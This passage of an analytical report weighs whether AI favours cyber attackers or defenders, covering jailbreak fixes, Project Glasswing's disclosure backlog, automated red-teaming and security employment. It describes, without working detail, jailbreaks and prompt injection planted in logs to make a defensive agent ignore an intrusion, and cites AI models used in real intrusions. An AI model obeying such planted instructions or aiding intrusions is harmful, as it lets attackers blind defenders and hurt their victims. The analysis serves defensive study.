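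Once inside, these attackers often steal the tokens that keep people logged in to online services. A token lets them return without a password or login code. Some steal tokens from a software supplier and use them to get into its customers' systems.

The filters still did some good, because an attacker can send a million emails for almost nothing, while a phone call takes a person's time and a convincing performance and reaches only one victim. The percentages don't show whether phishing as a whole declined, since they are shares of the intrusions Mandiant investigated, not counts of all attacks. Verizon's data offer some evidence that it did, with about a quarter fewer breaches that depended on tricking someone into a mistake, according to Healey and Jain in 2025.

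This pattern supports part of the claim that the race never ends, because attackers found another kind of attack after defenders reduced the first. But the new method can be slower or more expensive than the old one, so defenders can make progress even if the race never ends.

### How far the record applies to AI models

Programmers can often fix a software flaw exactly. Suppose a program sets aside space for a 64-character name but never checks the length, so a longer name overwrites other data. A programmer can add one line that rejects every longer name, no matter how many times an attacker sends it. A tester can confirm the fix by trying names of 64 and 65 characters.

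Training a model to resist a jailbreak makes the jailbreak less likely to work but doesn't rule it out. If training cuts a prompt's success rate from 50% to 0.5%, an attacker who sends it a thousand times will still succeed about five times, and a reworded version may work more often. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that generative AI lacks clear guarantees about its behaviour and that people have to treat its outputs as probabilistic. Developers may also have to repeat the training for each new model. A software patch normally carries over to the next version, but Fable 5.1 was easier to jailbreak than Fable 5.

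Real software patches are often less exact than the one in the example. Maddie Stone of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for secret flaws, studied the 18 zero-days that defenders had caught attackers using in the first half of 2022. At least nine were variants of flaws that developers had already patched. Some developers had blocked the particular attack they saw and left the underlying mistake in place, much as a company may block one jailbreak and miss similar ones. But a software developer can find the mistake in the code and correct it, whereas nobody can yet identify the part of a language model that makes a jailbreak work.

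The studies of flaw depletion are hard to apply to models. Ozment and Schechter could count software flaws and date each one from the source code, but researchers have no agreed way to tell whether two jailbreaks with different wording exploit one weakness or two. RAND's approach would be easier to copy. If a company recorded how often separate testers reported the same jailbreak, it could estimate how likely attackers were to find the jailbreaks its own red team had found.

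AI security teams also lack the basic records that software defenders have. Software flaws get public ID numbers, and several organisations list the ones attackers use. Without such lists for jailbreaks, nobody can calculate what share attackers exploit or whether that share is falling.

Companies that host their own models avoid the 43-day patching delay in Verizon's data, since they can update every user at once. Google got rid of most memory-safety flaws in new Android code by choosing a language that rules them out. That success is harder to copy in AI, where the closest equivalent is a design such as CaMeL, which works against prompt injection but not jailbreaks.

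The record of cybersecurity applies most directly to the ordinary software around a model. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck listed 28 exploited flaws in AI products, including tools for building models and running agents. Attackers used flaws in one of these tools, LangFlow, to break into systems and steal login details, probably those for services such as OpenAI and Claude. Developers can write exact fixes for flaws like these, but the fixes protect only the customers who install them.

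## Who gains more when AI automates attack and defence

Attackers and defenders can use the same AI models, often for the same work. If a model finds software flaws a hundred times faster than a person, both sides can find them that much faster. Who gains more depends on how much slow work each side has left to do, and defenders usually have more.

### What AI speeds up, and what it doesn't

Finding flaws has become much faster. On CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, language models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, 2026). Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, which is almost a fifth of the number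 of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

An attacker then has to build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something harmful. AI speeds this up too, especially for flaws the developer has already fixed, because the published fix shows where to look. Anthropic attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to such flaws, which remain on every device whose owner hasn't installed the fix.

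A model can draft a fix in minutes, but someone still has to confirm that the flaw is real and that the fix doesn't break anything else. Customers then have to install the fix, which is the step AI has changed least. Large organisations test updates before installing them because a faulty one could stop their business, and some older devices can't be updated at all.

If an attacker gets in first, defenders have to detect and remove him. AI can read far more activity logs than people can, but a person often has to decide whether an alert is real before shutting down a system that customers depend on. The National Academies list checking alerts, coordinating a response and installing patches among the tasks that are hard to speed up. They consider it easier to speed up scouting a target, finding flaws and tricking people, all of which attackers do.

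### When equal speed-ups help the attacker

Suppose an attacker and a software company start looking for the same flaw on the same day. Suppose also that AI makes finding the flaw, building the exploit and writing the fix each a hundred times faster, but customers still take a month to install the fix.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides find the flaw | 21 days | 5 hours |
| Attacker builds an exploit | 28 days | 7 hours |
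| Company writes a fix | 7 days | 2 hours |
| Customers install it | 30 days | 30 days |
| Attacker is ready after | 49 days | 12 hours |
| Customers are safe after | 58 days | 30 days |
| Time exposed | 9 days | 30 days |

The customers are safe in about half the time it used to take, yet they are exposed for more than three times as long. Before AI, the attacker was still working on his exploit while most of them were installing the fix. The time spent finding the flaw cancels out because both sides spend it, which leaves:

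time exposed = time to write the fix + time to install it − time to build the exploit

These customers would have to install the fix in about nine days to be as safe as before. If they installed it in two, they would be exposed for less than two days, and AI would have made them safer.

A company that runs the software on its own servers might install the fix in an hour. It would then be three weeks ahead of the attacker before AI but only four hours ahead with AI, so one slow meeting could now let the attacker act first.

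Defenders can also start earlier, by searching code for flaws before they release it. Starting early helps less with software already in use. If an attacker can turn a published fix into an exploit in seven hours, a customer who takes 30 days to install the fix is exposed for nearly all of that time, however early the company began searching.

### The case for offence

CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that the cost of running the best AI could favour attackers. Most older automated security tools needed little computing power, so a defender could afford to run them on everything. The most capable AI systems need much more, particularly when they work on a problem for a long time. If a bank had 2,000 systems and a thorough AI search cost $10,000 for each, the bank would spend $20 million to search them all, while an attacker could search five promising ones for $50,000.

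Defenders can reduce this disadvantage by sharing the work. Thousands of companies use the same programs, so one thorough search for flaws can protect all of them. The April 2026 Schneier on Security essay *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* makes this point but adds that attackers spread their costs too, since they can use one flaw in a popular program against many targets. The argument that defenders have a cost disadvantage is strongest for things each organisation has to check for itself, such as how its systems are connected and who has access to what.

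CNAS also expects AI to carry out whole attacks eventually, from scouting the target to doing the damage. Sophisticated attacks now take months of planning and thousands of hours of work, so they are hard to coordinate with a military campaign. CNAS cites the modest role of cyberattacks in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as an example. A government that could prepare such attacks in hours would find them much more useful in a war.

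Attackers can also tolerate more mistakes. An attacker whose agent fails at one hospital can try the next, but a hospital whose defensive agent wrongly disconnects its computers has caused the harm it wanted to prevent. Defenders therefore have more reason to keep a person in charge of important decisions, which slows them down.

### Who gets the defensive tools

AI could help defenders more than attackers on average and still leave many organisations worse off. Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected defenders early access to its Mythos model. The project began with about 50 partners (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). Anthropic later let in more organisations, and by October it had merged the project with its programme for verified security professionals into three levels of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating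 Is Still the Hard Part*).

An organisation can benefit from defensive AI without having access to it. When Microsoft uses AI to fix Windows, a small hospital gets the fix too, if it has someone to install it. But a criminal with an AI agent might find weaknesses at the hospital that Microsoft won't, such as an old account that a former employee can still use or a server that a supplier set up badly.

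Skilled people also have to act on what free tools find. Anthropic offers important open-source projects free scans by its strongest models, but its *OSS Scanner* page says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. A project with one overworked volunteer probably needs help more than most, but another hundred reports would make things worse.

Criminals can wait a few months for an open-weight model to catch up with a new model instead of applying for access to it. Early access is therefore most useful to organisations that can finish fixing their systems within those months.

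### The case for defence

In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (2026), Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict at Georgia Tech, expects AI to favour defenders. He reasons that attackers depend on deception and defenders on detection, and that AI is much better at detection. A model trained on a company's normal activity can flag unusual activity, and it generally improves with more data, which large organisations have. An attacker must do something original to avoid notice, and Maschmeyer thinks language models tend to reproduce patterns from their training data. He therefore expects AI to help defenders most where the stakes are highest, when skilled government hackers attack large, well-protected organisations.

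Better detection can have a large effect because an intruder usually has to take many steps. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker gets through unnoticed 60% of the time. If AI raises the chance of noticing each step to 20%, that falls to 11%.

That would probably stop a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry, but a gang that automated the same attack on 50 companies would still get into about five of them. Maschmeyer accepts a version of this, as he expects AI to make conflict between states less intense but to help criminals attack small organisations with weak defences.

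His cases mostly fit this pattern. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group had Claude do 80 to 90% of the work in attacks on about 30 targets. The attacks relied almost entirely on known hacking tools that well-equipped defenders can recognise, and most of them failed. A small group later used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government, but it needed more than 1,000 prompts. Human hackers had stolen over 15 times as much from the same government a month earlier.

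These cases are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Maschmeyer published his essay on 8 April, one day after Anthropic announced Glasswing. The leap in hacking ability with Mythos and GPT-5.5, and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July, make it hard to believe that language models are limited to simple, supervised attacks. But these events don't show whether the models can stay hidden in a well-watched network for months. Maschmeyer also suggests that better defences may explain the lack of major AI-powered attacks, but defenders would also see few such attacks if the attackers were good at hiding.

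Bruce Schneier bases his case for defence on repair, and hopes AI will find and fix flaws as part of writing software. In his most optimistic scenario, agents continually search all the software on a network and repair it automatically. They could also test each update on a copy of the customer's systems, which would shorten the slow installation step in the example above.

Schneier thinks this would favour defenders in new software but is less sure about old software, which often has no security team. Customers usually can't repair it themselves because the vendor controls the updates. For software that nobody can fix, he suggests having AI inspect incoming data and block attacks before they reach the flaw. In April he thought AI was still poor at writing secure fixes. By November Anthropic was attaching a fix or workaround to its reports where it could, though that doesn't show how many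 worked.

### What has to be true for defenders to gain more

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected nine common arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and asked how AI would change each. Lohn lists 44 likely effects and concludes that there is no single answer to which side gains more, because attackers and defenders have too many different goals.

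CSET says defenders could gain more than attackers if AI did defensive work reliably and defenders kept up with the faster discovery of flaws and new methods of attack. Defenders could then take advantage of controlling the systems under attack, for instance by adding checks that slow an intruder down. If either condition fails, faster discovery may just give attackers more flaws and methods to use.

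The National Academies expect attackers to gain more in the near term and think defenders could gain more later, given enough investment and coordination. They compare the present with the late 1990s, when companies connected their computers to the internet much faster than they learned to secure them. Many companies adopted better practices only after major break-ins. The Academies also warn that there is no widely accepted way to measure what AI can do in cyber operations, which will make it hard to tell when the advantage has shifted.

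### What Project Glasswing has found and fixed

Glasswing partly tests CSET's second condition, that defenders keep up with discovery. Its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June. Outsiders can't see most of what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products, but Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the figures for May, so we can see how they changed.

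| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of reported flaws without a patch tripled between the two dates, even though the share with a patch doubled. Over that period, the maintainers of open-source projects received about 21 reports a day and released about three fixes a day. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The real backlog is smaller because some of the reports are wrong.

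A widely quoted count overstates the gap between flaws reported and flaws fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared this count with the dashboard and found that the 217 are only part of the 629 flaws for which maintainers had released a patch, so 629 is the better measure of repair.

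VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also points out that Anthropic added 11,813 findings between 8 September and 2 November but marked only 15 more as fixed. This comparison is unfair to the maintainers, who couldn't fix flaws that nobody had told them about. Of the 37,966 possible flaws Anthropic's models had found by November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376. They judged 94% of those to be real, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reviewed findings. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" and admits it lacks the capacity to report everything its reviewers have confirmed.

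Anthropic has tried to get round this bottleneck by sending some projects reports that no outside expert has checked, which leaves the checking to the maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 such reports because they weren't vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity, and had yet to decide on the other nine. Since late October, they have accepted only public reports of low- and medium-severity flaws, because they were getting so many from all sources.

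Even accurate reports can take up a maintainer's time without preventing much harm. VulnCheck traced reports of 442 officially numbered flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. The flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or defenders may have fixed them before attackers could use them. VulnCheck favours the first explanation, but it sells data about which flaws matter, so it has some interest in showing that most don't.

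Checking reports more carefully before sending them seems to help get flaws fixed. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search for flaws, verifies each one, and includes evidence the maintainer can reproduce. He has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and 80% now have a fix. He may have picked easier projects, and maintainers can handle an average of eight reports per project far more easily than hundreds. But the result suggests that a defender short of reviewers should send fewer reports and check each one more carefully.

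### A shorter deadline

For serious flaws reported on or after 1 January 2027, Anthropic will normally give maintainers 30 days before publishing the details, down from 90 (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Developers of software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run power grids, can agree on a longer period.

Anthropic's reason is that other people's models increasingly find the same flaws, so a flaw is less likely to stay secret for three months. VulnCheck's figures give this some support. The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, though much of the rise may come from Anthropic updating its records in bulk. When others are more likely to find the same flaw, the case for fixing it is stronger, but defenders have less time to do it.

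But publishing an unfixed flaw tells attackers about something they can exploit in every copy of the software. The shorter deadline helps if it makes maintainers and their sponsors act faster. If a project has no one free to write the fix, attackers just learn about the flaw sooner. Anthropic also plans to publish serious flaws that have already passed the old deadline, after giving maintainers 30 more days.

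### Companies that repair their own software

Companies with paid security teams have done much better. Microsoft fixed a record 1,400 or so flaws in October 2026 and another 1,093 in November, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a similar effort by Anthropic on its own systems, though many of those issues may be minor.

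*Patch Tuesday 2026* (KBY Technologies, 2026) counts 5,552 flaws that Microsoft published in 2026 up to 30 November, 4.7 times as many as in 2025. Attackers had exploited 21 of them, compared with 23 the year before. This is some of the best evidence that AI is helping defenders, because repairs rose nearly fivefold without a matching rise in attacks. The 2026 count of exploited flaws may still grow, and it includes only those Microsoft marked as exploited, so it may miss attacks on customers slow to install a fix.

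Defenders can benefit from AI even when attackers find a flaw first. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*, reports that a researcher had found, with Claude's help, the one flaw in November's release that attackers were already using. The discovery let Microsoft fix the flaw for everyone who installed the update.

Together these results suggest that AI already helps defenders who own their software, employ people to repair it and can get updates to customers quickly. Volunteers who maintain free software have the same tools for finding flaws but far less capacity to repair them. Companies build their products partly from that free software, so repairing their own code can still leave them exposed to flaws the volunteers haven't yet repaired.

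### Automated red-teaming of AI models

The software around AI models has the same gap between finding flaws and fixing them. Researchers at Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI assistants use other programs. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that developers had fixed the five flaws the researchers made public, but not many of the others.

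The models themselves are different. A jailbreak is a working attack as soon as someone finds it, so the attacker has no exploit left to build. In the formula above, the last term becomes zero:

time exposed = time to write the fix + time to install it

A company that hosts its own model can also install a fix almost immediately. But if the company and an attacker find the same jailbreak on the same day, the attacker can use it until the fix is ready. The company can avoid this only by finding the jailbreak first.

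Automated red-teaming, in which one model searches for attacks on another, can help an AI company keep pace with attackers. The company can use its newest model as the attacker before anyone outside has access. Google DeepMind's tests suggest that this is useful, because Gemini 4 Argon found weaknesses in itself that older models had missed. The company can also see what its classifiers flagged, make millions of attempts without losing its account, and train the model on the attacks that worked.

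An outsider can run a similar search with an open-weight model but learns less from each attempt. Publishing a new search method helps both sides, though the company gains more if it can test and fix its model before release.

Relying on AI for defence also gives attackers something new to attack. An agent that looks for intruders has to read emails, logs and files that the intruders may have written. They could plant instructions in these to make the agent ignore the break-in, an attack called prompt injection. Schneier thinks it is unclear whether anyone will ever solve this problem, and lists it among the main unknowns in his optimistic scenario. Defenders can limit the damage by restricting what the agent may do, but then people have to do more of the work.

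To find out whether automated red-teaming helps defenders more than attackers, researchers would have to improve the tools on both sides. Suppose they measure how much it costs an attacker to find a universal jailbreak and get these hypothetical results.

| | Team uses last year's tools | Team uses this year's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses last year's tools | $5,000 | $60,000 |
| Attacker uses this year's tools | $400 | ? |

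The top row shows a twelvefold improvement and the first column shows attacks becoming more than 90% cheaper, but neither comparison shows who gained more. The new tools have helped the team more if the missing figure is above $5,000, and the attacker more if it is below. Existing experiments mostly change one side at a time. Kurakin and colleagues gave the attacker a better model but didn't strengthen the defence, while SecPO's designers improved the defence and reused an existing search attack.

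The attackers in such a test should be independent of the team and use different tools, because a model trained against one tool may resist only the attacks that tool tends to produce. The researchers should also check that the better-defended model doesn't refuse legitimate requests more often.

A company could collect simpler evidence by recording what share of the jailbreaks reported by outsiders its own automated search had already found. If that share rose from 20% to 80% while outsiders' tools kept improving, the company would be finding most attacks before outsiders did. Outside testers with privileged access still found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 despite OpenAI's very large automated search, which suggests that automated search is not yet that effective.

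## Does successful defence reduce the demand for defenders?

If a company's automated search found nearly every jailbreak before outsiders did, the company might stop paying people to look for them. Successful defence could reduce demand for defenders in other ways too. Managers may cut a team because they can't see the attacks it prevents, or because they decide, perhaps correctly, that more protection isn't worth its price. A class of attack may disappear and leave its specialists with little to do. Software may also take over defenders' work, but this can happen even while attackers are winning, so it doesn't show that defence has succeeded.

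### Attacks that nobody sees

A year without a breach looks the same whether the security team stopped ten attacks or there were none to stop. Willemson notes in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* that a company can measure the return on most investments by the income they bring, and asks how anyone can measure a loss that never happened. He doubts that there will ever be a single correct answer.

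Suppose a company spends $2 million a year on its security team, loses $500,000 to attacks, and would have lost $6 million without the team. The team saves it $3.5 million a year after covering its own cost. But the $6 million doesn't appear in any accounts, so a new finance director may think the company is spending $2 million on a $500,000 problem. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) cites research that finds companies spend less on security than would be best for society, partly because the benefits are hard to see as profit.

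AI companies have better evidence than most, because they can run the same attacks with a safeguard on and off, as Anthropic did with its early classifiers. A test like this shows that the safeguard works, but not how many people would have used the jailbreaks it blocked or how much harm those jailbreaks would have done.

### When more protection isn't worth its price

A company may also have a good reason to spend less. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published what became the standard model of how much a company should spend on security. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains it for managers. The company could lose an amount *L* in a breach, which has probability *v* if the company does nothing more. Spending *z* on extra security lowers that probability to *S*(*z*, *v*), so:

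net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The company should keep spending until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss. The model assumes that each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before. For the two families of *S* that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best amount to spend, *z*\*, never exceeds a fixed share of the expected loss:

z\* ≤ vL / e ≈ 0.37 × vL

*e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If a breach would cost $10 million and has a 40% chance of happening, the expected loss is $4 million and the ceiling is about $1.47 million. If the chance falls to 10%, the ceiling falls to about $0.37 million. By this reasoning, a team that makes its company much safer also weakens the case for hiring another defender.

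But the best amount to spend can be far below the ceiling. In one of Gordon and Loeb's two families, each unit of spending multiplies the chance of a breach by the starting chance. If a unit is $1 million, a 40% chance becomes 16% after the first million and 6.4% after the second. With $10 million at stake, this gives the following results.

| Chance of a breach before extra spending | Expected loss | Ceiling | Best extra spending |
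|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $9.5 million | $3.49 million | nothing |
| 80% | $8 million | $2.94 million | $2.60 million |
| 40% | $4 million | $1.47 million | $1.42 million |
| 10% | $1 million | $0.37 million | $0.36 million |

At 95%, the first million lowers the chance only to about 90%, which prevents $475,000 of expected loss, less than the million spent. At 80%, it lowers the chance to 64% and prevents $1.6 million. Progress can therefore make a company want more defenders if its defences were nearly hopeless before, and it weakens the case for hiring only once they are fairly good.

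The model also covers only additional spending. The 10% row applies if the chance of a breach will stay at 10% without further effort, as it might after a programmer fixes faulty code. If the chance is 10% only because people watch the system every day, it will rise when they leave. A company deciding whether to keep those people should start from the chance of a breach without them, which may still be 40%.

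Most AI safeguards need upkeep of this kind, because each new model can weaken them. The University of Maryland's business school (Maryland Smith, 2026) describes the Gordon-Loeb model as static but says companies can keep updating its inputs. An AI company would have to update them at every release. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, 2021) extends the model to defences that wear out over time, and finds that companies should buy more protection than the original model suggests. The original in effect overstates the cost of owning defences.

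The 37% ceiling has exceptions. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), later work proved that the ceiling holds whenever *S* is log-convex in spending, meaning that the percentage by which each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk never rises. Some defences don't meet this condition, such as an interpreter like CaMeL's, which protects nobody when half built but stops nearly every injection once finished. *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do* (2006) quotes Willemson's summary of his counterexamples, in which a company should spend up to 50% of the expected loss, or close to 100% under slightly looser assumptions.

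The original model also includes only the company's own losses. If a breach has a 40% chance of happening and would cost the company $10 million and other people $90 million, the ceiling on security spending is $14.7 million for society, ten times the company's own. Much of the harm from a jailbreak falls on people who have no contract with the AI company, so the company could cut its team at a point that makes sense for its shareholders but is far too early for everyone else.

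### Solved problems and better tools

A specialist who only knows how to find SQL injection has less to do once developers use parameterised queries. Memory-safety specialists also have less to do as Google moves Android to Rust. But few people have such narrow skills, and most can learn to look for something else.

Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, expects penetration testers to be among the first whose work AI disrupts. Companies pay them to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. In *After the Buggy Whip*, an essay published by CERIAS, Purdue's security research centre, he compares them to the people who cleaned up after the roughly 100,000 horses that worked in New York in 1900. Software makers keep shipping products with predictable defects, and the testers clean up after them. AI makes this cleanup cheaper but doesn't prevent the defects, so Spafford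 thinks it will continue until companies change how they make software.

Spafford argues that new technology changes fields without ending them. Easier programming languages produced more programmers, and most companies that moved to cloud computing needed different IT staff, often more of them. He expects cybersecurity to have more work in twenty years than it has now. But his examples come from fields that grew, and stable hands lost their jobs even as transport grew. People also travelled more when travel became cheaper, whereas nobody wants security for its own sake. The comparison works better if cheap security encourages companies to connect more systems and give AI agents more power, because they then have more to protect.

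Whether better tools reduce the number of jobs depends on how fast the work grows:

people needed = amount of work ÷ work each person can do

Suppose ten analysts check 1,000 security alerts a day, and an AI tool lets each of them check three times as many. The company now needs only four analysts. If the number of alerts also triples, it still needs all ten.

### Where new work comes from

Attackers create some of the new work by changing methods, as they did when they moved from email to the telephone. AI tools that look for flaws create more, because someone has to sort through the reports and fix the flaws that are real.

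This work can grow quickly, as it did in October 2026. AI had found flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, and customers rushed to learn whether they were exposed. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a team at the security company Armadin spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which didn't work. Troy Bettencourt, who runs incident response at Palo Alto Networks, said investigations that one consultant could once handle now took five to 20 people. His company was moving staff from other projects, and its subcontractors had no spare capacity.

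The same people told Sabin why this might not lead to lasting jobs. Samantha Lewis of Armadin said the number of people needed to defend against such attacks was becoming "entirely untenable", which is why security firms are automating more of the work. Bettencourt's staff were exhausted and afraid that the tools meant to help them would replace them. A sudden rise in work can therefore increase hiring for a while but also give companies a stronger reason to automate.

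Rules create work that doesn't depend on how many attacks succeed. Japan's economy ministry, METI, is preparing to rate companies' security from three to five stars, and companies will need outside certification for four stars or more. In Kanai and Matsuura's model, a company without a rating loses business as more customers ask for one, so it has to invest in security even if nobody attacks it. The model also shows that if subsidies make three stars cheap, companies may do only what that rating requires. The rules would then keep compliance staff employed without making the companies much safer.

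### How a cut can bring the attacks back

A company that cuts its security team after a quiet year may not see the effect at first. Suppose an AI company blocks each new jailbreak in two days, and attackers then take 30 days to find another, so they have a working jailbreak about 6% of the time. Each day of exposure costs the company $20,000. The company then halves the team to save $1 million a year, and blocking a jailbreak now takes 20 days.

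| | Days to find a jailbreak | Days to repair it | Time exposed | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full team | 30 | 2 | 6% | $0.46 million |
| After the cut | 30 | 20 | 40% | $2.9 million |
| After attackers respond | 15 | 20 | 57% | $4.2 million |

The last row accounts for attackers' incentives. A jailbreak that works for 20 days is worth more to them than one that works for two, so more people search for jailbreaks. The cut may still seem wise for the first month, before anyone finds the next jailbreak.

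Kanai and Matsuura build on an earlier model of Matsuura's in which security spending lowers both the chance that an attack succeeds and the chance that anyone attacks at all. They suggest that attackers who look up companies' published star ratings may skip the well-rated companies. A low number of attacks may therefore result from the security team's work, and a manager would be wrong to take it as a sign that the team is unnecessary.

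There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cybersecurity Skills Gaps Now Outpace Headcount Shortages, ISC2 Workforce Study Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of the professionals surveyed thought cutting security staff made a breach more likely. Those professionals know the work well, but their own jobs are at stake. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare breaches at companies that cut their teams with breaches at similar companies that didn't.

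### What the job figures show

The available figures cover cybersecurity as a whole, of which AI security is a small part. ISC2 (2025), an association of security professionals, surveyed 16,029 of them for its latest workforce study. Budget cuts affected 36% and layoffs 24%, each one percentage point less than the year before. ISC2 attributes the pressure to economic conditions. ITPro's *Cyber budget cuts are slowing down* reports that a third said their organisations lacked the resources to staff their teams adequately, and 29% said they couldn't afford people with the skills they needed. These employers had cut spending while they still had work for defenders to do, which one would not expect if successful defence had removed the need for them.

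US employers have also been advertising fewer security jobs. *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), from the staffing firm CyberSN, counts 235,786 postings in the first nine months of 2026, 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025. But 2025 had unusually many postings, and the 2026 figure is only about 4% below the 2024 figure. Postings also don't measure how many people have jobs, because a company that keeps its staff has no reason to advertise.

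The types of work have changed more than the total. These figures are estimates based on CyberSN's totals and its rounded share for each type.

| Type of work | Postings, January to September 2023 | Same months of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 273,498 | 235,786 | −14% |
| Governance, risk and compliance | about 25,700 | about 34,900 | +36% |
| Attack testing | about 12,600 | about 10,800 | −14% |
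| Incident response | about 11,200 | about 8,500 | −24% |
| Defence, including security analysts | about 128,800 | about 97,900 | −24% |

Compliance work grew while most other work shrank, which suggests that rules sustain some of the demand. Attack testing fell no faster than the total over the three years. Postings for penetration testers then dropped 26.6% between the second and third quarters of 2026, as one would expect if Spafford is right, although one quarter is too short to show a trend. Demand for incident response looks weak in this count, even though Sabin found responders overwhelmed a few weeks later. The count ended before the October attacks, and companies may have met some of the new demand by reassigning existing staff.

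Successful defence can't explain much of the overall fall. If it could, attacks or losses should have dropped first, but counts of exploited flaws were rising in 2026. Automation is a more plausible cause. *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey by the security vendor Barracuda in which 56% of organisations had made staff cuts linked to AI, split evenly between entry-level and more senior roles. Almost all respondents also reported skills gaps, and half said their teams had to support growing digital operations without more resources. Barracuda sells automated security products, so it benefits if people think AI can do this work.

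Ordinary cost-cutting explains some of the layoffs that companies blame on AI. *CrowdStrike cuts 500 jobs as AI reshapes company operations* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) reports that the security firm cited AI when it cut 5% of its workforce, but that the cuts were also part of a plan to run more efficiently and reach $10 billion in annual recurring revenue. SentinelOne cut 8% of its workforce in May 2026 to focus on AI and other growing products, and SightsIn Plus reports that the company also faced strong rivals and narrowing margins. Deepwatch, which had about 250 employees, cited AI when it laid off 60 to 80 of them. One employee told TechCrunch that this explanation "sounds like bullshit" (*Cybersecurity firm Deepwatch lays off dozens, citing move to "accelerate" AI investment*). These layoffs covered whole companies, so some of the people who left may have worked in sales or administration.

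The US Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects employment of information security analysts to grow. Its *Information Security Analysts* puts US employment at 192,900 in 2025 and projects 233,400 in 2035, a rise of 21%, compared with 3% for all jobs. The previous projection, listed in O*NET OnLine's *Texas Employment Trends*, was for 29% growth, from 182,800 in 2024 to 234,900 in 2034. The Bureau therefore expects about as many jobs as before, but a year later. Much of the drop in the growth rate comes from the higher starting figure.

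These projections are weak evidence of how AI will affect the occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) says the agency generally adjusts for new technologies conservatively, for instance when there is convincing evidence of a long-term change. If AI began to replace analysts quickly in 2026, a forecast made that August would probably miss most of the effect.

### Why bug bounties closed

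Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws. If companies were closing them because nobody could find more flaws, that would be good evidence that successful defence reduces demand for defenders, but the best-known closures in 2026 happened for the opposite reason.

The curl project started its bug bounty in April 2019. According to The Stack, it led to about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for just over $100,000 in rewards, or roughly $1,150 each. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that the bounty would stop on 31 January, to reduce "terror reporting". Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, told The Stack that a flood of low-quality reports was putting the system at risk. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of the bounty company HackerOne, replied that projects could deal with AI-generated reports without ending their bounties, though open-source projects have limited resources for this.

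HackerOne later stopped taking submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) reports that AI had sped up the discovery of flaws so much that the people receiving the reports couldn't check and fix them all. It also says that Google had stopped accepting AI-generated reports in March.

So these programmes had plenty of reported flaws but too few people to handle them. Easier discovery made the average finder less valuable and people who could check and repair flaws more valuable. OpenAI, by contrast, raised its bounties in November 2026, so outsiders' discoveries were still worth paying for, even to a company with a very large automated search of its own.

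### Which skills keep their value

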